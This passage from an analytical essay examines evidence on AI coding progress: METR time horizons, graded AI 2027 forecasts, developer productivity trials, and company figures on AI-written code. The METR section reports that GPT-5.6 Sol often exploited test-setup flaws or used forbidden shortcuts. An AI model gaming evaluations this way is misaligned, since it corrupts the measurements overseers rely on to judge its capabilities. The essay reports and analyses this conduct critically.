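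The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's odds of success also vary between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

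The human times also come from people who were new to the code. Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real fixes from METR's own projects. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results were in line with the contractors' times. At that ratio, an eight-hour horizon corresponds to roughly half an hour to an hour and a half of an experienced employee's work.

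### Doubling times from 2019 to 2026

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and Kwa and colleagues estimated 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. From GPT-2 to o3, horizons doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). On the new suite, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161), compared with 165 days (129 to 211) on the old suite. Since 2024, horizons on the new suite had doubled every 89 days.

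Some of that acceleration comes from the change of tasks. That change cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
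| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) had forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable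 share of compute, but there was no sign of that by November. Kwa and colleagues' original extrapolation reached a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from a work week, they would reach a working month around mid-2027.

Two outside reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human task times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

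The other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the fast growth after GPT-4 may have come from models passing through this easier range. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, and the time horizon rose twelvefold from that model to Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 100 days. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, the doubling time would be about 145 days, which is faster than the long-run trend.

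### Why the suite ran out of long tasks

To measure a model, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. By February 2026, its suite had few tasks left that were too hard. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and METR's David Rein warned that the description of its estimate as "extremely noisy" was meant literally, according to Understanding AI. The Decoder reported that no task was longer than 30 hours and only five of the 228 were 16 hours or longer. METR now labels any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Its spring 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, 16 hours or more, is in that range.

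Adding long tasks to a benchmark is slow and expensive, because timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a working week and the attempt may fail. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and estimated the rest.

With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis can change the results substantially, and METR (2026) tested several of these choices in March. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because that removes a handful of machine-learning problems on which it did very well. Surprisingly, when METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Perfect scores on easy tasks let the fitted curve drop more steeply, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

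The measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol was even less reliable. METR (2026) found that the model often exploited flaws in the test setup or used forbidden shortcuts. Counting those runs as failures gives the 11.3 hours in the table, while counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Dropping them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

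### The authors' own grading of 2025

In February 2026, AI Futures compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted, and puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure of 58 to 66% comes from combining predictions within each category before averaging across categories, which limits the weight of compute, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category gives a lower score, but it is reasonable because a company can buy chips on schedule without its models improving on schedule.

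*AI 2027* clearly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from large open-source software projects, with tests that check each fix. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 had the actual best score, 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. Respondents to a survey were also too optimistic, expecting 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual result was 81%.

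By spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, so models reached the predicted score less than a year late. By then the benchmark had become a poor way to compare strong models. Opus 4.6 scored no higher on it than Opus 4.5, although its METR horizon was more than twice as long. Passing the tests also doesn't mean the code is good enough to use. Human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed, because the code was poor or broke project conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

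The commercial predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, though its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Compute mostly grew as expected, but the authors doubt any company had completed a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

They also graded AI's uplift to software research, the prediction closest to the explosion argument, as behind schedule. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their new figure for the end of the year was about the same as the scenario's starting figure, but they had not measured a shortfall. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, with the relevant exception that they judged AI to have become a real help to programmers but to be contributing less to the rest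 of the research process.

If reality continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation relies heavily on the 2025 data because it stretches the whole scenario by a similar factor. In the scenario, AI barely speeds up research in 2025. The multipliers of 5, 25 and more that compress the later stages come in 2027, so even a perfect score for 2025 would not have tested them.

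### One prediction with two grades

The reported pace for time horizons is either 1.04 or 0.66. Both figures come from the same measurements and differ because of an error in a graph.

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* produced many possible paths for the 80% horizon, and one that was meant to match the scenario was published as a graph. On that graph, each doubling took less time than the last, and the horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was measured at 25 minutes. A commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the model. However, the graph didn't match the model. Measured horizons were progressing at 0.66 times the pace of the published line, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model's simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

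The lower number is the fair grade for the prediction readers saw, and the higher one for the reasoning behind it. Neither is much evidence of whether a superhuman coder was on track for 2027, because quite different paths can lead to the same date. On the old model's central path, the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 is about three work weeks. On a path of the same overall speed in the newer model, it is about a year, some 17 times longer.

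The results from late 2026 appear to fall short of both. If the work week in METR's November update refers to 50% success, as its headline figures usually do, and the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, then the 80% horizon is now between 7 and 10 hours. At the current doubling rate, that is more than a year behind the three-week path. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks again, but it suggests that progress looked "on pace" in early 2026 partly because the curves had not yet separated.

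### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

Opinion still swung sharply. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps. The *AI 2027* team also moved its dates later during 2025.

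When Ajeya Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6, released in February, was estimated at 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

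Cotra, who had by then joined METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally. She gave more weight to Opus 4.6 having at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and to agents having written a web browser or a compiler from very precise specifications. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The work-week horizon that METR reported in November is close to the 80th percentile of her January forecast. The January forecast was too slow, but she may have overcorrected.

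Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, changed direction in April and moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's four main reasons were METR's new suite, the newly measured models, a shorter estimate of the current doubling time (4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, down from 5.5), and, for Kokotajlo, a lower bar for the capability required. The first three come directly from METR's chart, so the update is best read as a careful response to one piece of evidence. The group also cited the commercial success of coding agents and researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner. It moved its dates earlier again in November 2026.

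### What horizon would automate coding

Kokotajlo's revised threshold shows how loosely the benchmark is connected to the milestone. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Nobody knows how to derive the right threshold, and one could argue that it should be far lower than a year.

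Cotra argues that longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month's project divides more easily, and a year's project almost always consists of shorter pieces that a team works on in parallel. If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on software of any size, with some of them managing the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. She gave a 10% chance that AI would do *all* of AI R&D by the end of 2026, and noted that this would also take research judgment and creativity, which METR's software tasks hardly measure.

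The tasks are also unusually tidy, which is a more basic difficulty. They come with complete instructions, and a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best under the same conditions, so the benchmark tests the skills that companies can most easily improve. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance on the messier half was improving about as quickly as on the less messy half.

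That second finding matters for forecasting because, if real work is always harder than the benchmark by the same factor, horizons on real work follow the benchmark trend after a fixed delay. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons, estimated from models' general benchmark scores, with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The difference between contractors and experienced staff could explain much of such a gap. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half.

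Naam argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, agents could keep doubling their horizon on METR's tasks without getting much closer to replacing a company's engineers. His evidence covers four months at one company, though, and a single new model could close much of the gap.

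## Trials and field data on programmers who use AI

An agent that can finish a two-hour benchmark task doesn't necessarily save a programmer two hours. She still has to describe the task, read the result and fix it, and if she knows the code well, she may have been faster making the change herself. Researchers have measured the actual saving by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on real tasks, and by following large numbers of programmers as they started using the tools.

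### The 2025 trial

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to well-known open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were old and large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

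Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

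Earlier studies often counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise both without getting more work done, because it writes longer code and makes it easy to split one change into several. In this trial, the developers defined each job before random assignment, so only the time it took could vary.

The developers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made jobs take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for that using the developers' own predictions.

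The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. Work that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Yet they were reasonably good at predicting how long individual jobs would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their predictions and the actual times.

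Screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, which is evidence against inexperience with the tools as the cause. All of these comparisons are uncertain because the study had only 16 developers.

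The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, among programmers who had unusually little need of them. Claude Code was still a research preview. Even then, according to Becker and colleagues, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix on these projects, though they left out tests and documentation. The gap between felt and measured speed is likely to matter for longer, because so much later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speedup. In a survey by METR (2026), its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they had this result in mind. One trial isn't enough to set a standard correction for such estimates, and nobody knows whether the error stays the same size as the tools improve.

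### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published estimates from the second trial in February 2026 and warned readers not to rely on them.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
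| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same 16 | from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning developers, 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the new intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish a speedup. The estimated gain is smaller for the new recruits, which is a little odd because some of their projects were smaller and newer, and the first trial gave reason to expect larger gains on such projects. The difference may be due to chance or to the problems that led METR to distrust the data.

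The main problem with the trial is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing share refused to take part if it meant doing half their work by hand. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. If such tasks made up a quarter of a developer's work, measured by how long it would take by hand, and AI made no difference to the rest, AI would cut total working time by more than a fifth, but a trial that excluded those tasks would find no effect.

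METR had also reduced pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. METR thinks the lower rate contributed to the refusals but attributes most of the change to developers expecting more from AI.

The time a task took had also become hard to measure. A developer might start an agent, work on something else for an hour, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. That task took 70 minutes by the clock but little more than ten minutes of attention, and it's not obvious which number to report. Some developers also abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those.

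METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, though developers' refusals to work without AI are only weak evidence of a speedup. The developers in the first trial also liked using AI, and believed it was making them faster while it was slowing them down. A programmer may prefer to use an agent because it makes the work less tiring, even if it doesn't make it faster.

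Every fix to the design has a drawback. Assigning each programmer to work either always with AI or always without it would stop them from withholding tasks, but it would deter even more volunteers and give less precise results. Giving everyone the same tasks would avoid the selection problem but lose the realism that made the first trial persuasive. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay.

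### A company that doubled its code changes

Studies based on company records don't need to recruit people to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and set no limits on their use.

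The target was met, or nearly met, in the tenth month. Developers active in April 2026 opened an average of 44.3 pull requests that month, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on developers having started at different times. They compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This cancels out anything that affects everyone in a given month, such as holidays or pressure to meet the target. They estimated that starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and that continued use raised it to 1.46 times its level without AI.

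But the subtraction also removes any benefit of AI that reached the whole company at once, for example through automated code review. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure depends on the choice of method. Two other estimators, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give an average effect of adoption of 14 to 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly attribute gains from growing use of AI to the passage of time. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but people with a lot of code to ship also have more reason to use AI, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference AI caused.

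There's little sign that people split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But a larger pull request doesn't necessarily contain more useful work. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more code per hour of predicted work, yet they were slower.

The two studies' results are closer when compared on older code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the company's code created since 2022, but by only 12%, not clearly different from zero, in older parts. METR's 16 developers worked on code that was ten years old on average. The company's newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the larger gain there.

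Much of the extra work fell to reviewers. The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from 19% to 84%. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from a first human review to a decision than comparable changes by the same author.

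The proportion of changes that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, although the number of reversals per developer rose. This suggests that quality didn't fall sharply, but it only covers errors bad enough for someone to undo the whole change, not ordinary bugs, outages or code that is hard to maintain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on some of these problems from the analytics vendor Faros AI, which covered 22,000 developers by May 2026. Individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. These data come from many companies and have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence of AI's effects than the single-company study.

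### From code to released software

Merged changes are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tried to trace the gain through to finished software, using public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and Microsoft's internal records of who used which tool. Their data cover more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; supervised agents, which work alongside the programmer in real time; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and submit a finished pull request.

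Developers with no visible AI use in 2025 may have been using it privately, so Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They measured how each person's output changed from the weeks before the adoption date to weeks 21 to 30 after it.

People often adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. To check for this, the team ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, the saved changes that make up a programmer's work. Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting rise of 23%, some of which Docker may have caused. Supervised agents were associated with a rise of 109%, so busy periods can't account for most of that increase.

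| What is counted | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | about +30% |

A release is a packaged version of a program that people can install, and it is the closest thing in the table to finished output. The fall from 180% for commits to 30% for releases is the study's best-known result, but it slightly overstates the contrast. The last column adds up separate estimates for each generation, and autonomous agents add to the commits but not to the releases, because they can't publish a release themselves. For supervised agents alone, the figure falls from 109% to 20%, which is still more than fivefold.

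The 180% figure also averages each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a full-time professional. Among the most active quarter of developers, who made about 20 commits a week, supervised agents raised commits by 62%, which is probably a better estimate of what professionals gained.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by modeling production as a chain of stages. At each stage, people combine the previous stage's output with their own effort, for instance by reviewing code or deciding what belongs in a release. The researchers fitted a CES function to the autocomplete results and found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a very poor substitute for human effort in later stages. With the fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if people put no more effort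 into those stages.

This elasticity relates code to the human work that follows it. Whether compute would hold back an intelligence explosion depends on a different elasticity, the one between labour and experiment compute in economic models of AI research. Agents already exceed the elasticity discussed here, so it does not limit them. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. As agents take over more of these stages, less of the gain should be lost before release.

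The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share that received fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. Developers may be publishing apps without enough testing and polish, or people may have no attention to spare for more apps. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

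The two studies also differ on why the gains grew over time, which matters for the feedback in the explosion argument. If the gains come from better models, each new model should speed programmers up further, whereas gains from learning to use the tools could level off once everyone has learned. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect rose sharply among the earliest adopters of Claude Code after the release of Opus 4.5, and they attribute the rise to the model. In the company study, He and colleagues found that AI users gained no more than non-users after any new release, but that output rose with accumulated use. However, only 36 people at the company were still working without AI after the last release, so the study could easily have missed an effect of better models. The GitHub evidence is somewhat stronger on this point, although it also rests on timing.

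### Rewriting whole programs

Averages can hide what agents do under the best conditions. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand, and memory errors kept causing crashes. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. The translation took 11 days, and Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model the company had not yet released.

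Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. He also had agents determine how long each piece of data needs to stay in memory, and he tried the process on three files before translating all 1,448. In the main run, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for errors in the translation, and another corrected them. When something failed repeatedly, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing the code himself. Early on, for example, the copies kept overwriting each other's work, so he forbade the commands responsible.

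Claude Code began shipping with the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, about five weeks after the translation, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun not yet released to the public, which supports the claim that the Rust version had shipped.

Agents are unusually well suited to translating existing programs. The new program should do what the old one does, so nobody has to decide what to build. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same million or so checks could run on the new version unchanged. A large translation also splits into many files that agents can work on in parallel. These conditions remove most of the human work that offsets the gain from agents on other tasks.

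The time saved is also easy to overstate. Sumner had ruled out a year-long rewrite, and without AI he would have kept Bun in Zig and tried to prevent memory errors through stricter coding rules. The 11-day rewrite gave him something valuable that he would otherwise have done without, but it did not save him a year of planned work.

Agents can produce software on this scale without an original to copy. OpenAI describes a new internal codebase of about a million lines that three engineers built with Codex in five months. That took far longer than the Bun translation, and line counts are a poor measure of how difficult either job was.

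### What carries over to AI laboratories

AI companies differ from these settings in ways that mostly point to larger gains. Their engineers use the tools heavily, have large budgets for them and can work with models before release, as Sumner did. Much research code is also new and short-lived. A script that tests one idea is more like the newer code at the company that doubled its output than like a ten-year-old open-source project. METR's 19% slowdown is therefore very weak evidence about an AI laboratory in late 2026. Larger gains are less certain for the software that manages large training runs, since it is big and long-lived, and a mistake in it can waste a great deal of computing time.

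Review may also slow laboratories less, either because they need less of it or because they skip it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. For pull requests that did show a trace, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor. Among a group of highly automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% before agents arrived, and it then fell below 30%. The organisations' public code may not resemble their private code.

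Skipping review is riskier in research than these numbers make it look. Users complain when a bug breaks an app, but a bug in an experiment may produce a believable result, and the researchers may then spend weeks of computing time following it up.

The last stage of the chain is different because an AI company doesn't have to find customers for an experiment. The flat demand for new apps therefore doesn't indicate what happens there. Chips and research taste may set the limit instead, so the increase in a laboratory's research output could be higher or lower than the 30% rise in releases.

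In the GitHub data, programmers' gains were largest in lines of code and shrank at almost every step towards a release, so the size of the gain depends on what is counted. The equivalent of a release in AI research is a completed experiment that someone has understood, and none of these studies counted such experiments.

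## AI companies' figures on how much of their code AI writes

AI companies can measure their own internal work, which outsiders rarely can, and the figure they publish most often is the share of their code that AI writes. At Anthropic, this share rose from a few percent to over 90% in about a year and a half. The rise is good evidence for the first step of the premise, that agents automate coding, but much weaker evidence for the second, that research labour speeds up, because that depends on how valuable the code is and how much of research consists of writing code.

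### Amodei's 90% prediction

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code between June and September that year. He added that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" by around March 2026. Until Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Claude had written a low single-digit percentage of the code at Anthropic.

That autumn, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought the prediction had failed, though he called the situation "somewhat complicated". In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he guessed that AI wrote a majority of the code Anthropic's staff committed and a larger share of their single-use scripts.

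The disagreement is largely about what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. A stricter count includes only lines that staff merge into the production codebase. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Claude's share by this count was over 80% in May. Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing put Claude's share of contributions to the codebase at over 90% for September. If the filing uses the strict count, Amodei's prediction came true at his own company roughly a year late.

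The LeMagIT headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) changed the claim from 90% of Anthropic's code to 90% of Claude's code, which sounds much closer to self-improvement. But Anthropic's codebase also contains its products and internal tools, and better code for those doesn't make the next model smarter.

### Eight times the code, then 45 times

Favaro and Clark also reported that daily code output per engineer was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the essay they give the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but output per engineer stayed flat until the end of 2024, so the choice of baseline matters less than how Anthropic counts. METR's Thomas Kwa, who analysed the figure in July, notes that it is total output divided by the number of active contributors, meaning everyone who authored a change in the past twelve months. The figure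 is therefore a mean, although Favaro and Clark attribute it to "the typical engineer". A few people running many agents could raise the mean a lot even if most of their colleagues' output rose much less.

Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. On quality, they report that many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. They also report that Claude Code succeeded without correction on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though a Claude model judged the results.

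The filing reported a much larger increase. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. That is more than five times the figure for the previous quarter. Earlier increases were much smaller, with output per person at 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. Agents may have improved abruptly over the summer. But the essay's figures are for merged code per contributor, while the filing's are for contributed code per engineer, and a wider definition of code or a narrower definition of engineer could account for part of the difference.

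The filing's two numbers are also hard to reconcile. At 45 times the 2024 volume, an engineer's entire 2024 output would be only about 2% of the new total. If Claude wrote just over 90%, the remainder, nearly 10%, is about four times what an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review almost certainly don't write four times as much by hand. More likely, some of the remainder is code that other software generates automatically, and Anthropic's tracking misses some of what Claude writes. Favaro and Clark give this explanation for their own figure.

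Anthropic has commercial and political uses for these numbers. It sells Claude Code, and its own engineers' use of the product is the best advertisement for it. Fortune (2026) noted that the June essay came out as the company was preparing to go public and urging an industry-wide pause in AI development. A steep rise in the numbers helps its case with both investors and policymakers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan. The legal risk of misstating facts to investors is a reason to believe the count, but it doesn't show that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as one in 2024.

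### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has said more about the jobs its agents do than about the share of its code that AI writes. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said that early versions of the model had helped debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. This is closer to the feedback loop in the intelligence-explosion argument than a count of AI-written lines would be, but OpenAI's description doesn't include a measure of how much the model helped, so it could have saved the team a day or a month.

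By September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

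OpenAI's research organisation was by then running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures running time, so it doesn't mean three times the research. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the count. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports six agent hours for every employee hour at Anthropic in August. That is about twice OpenAI's ratio, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gets twice as much out of its agents.

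OpenAI's November follow-up is more useful because it includes failures. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They also passed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that some researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

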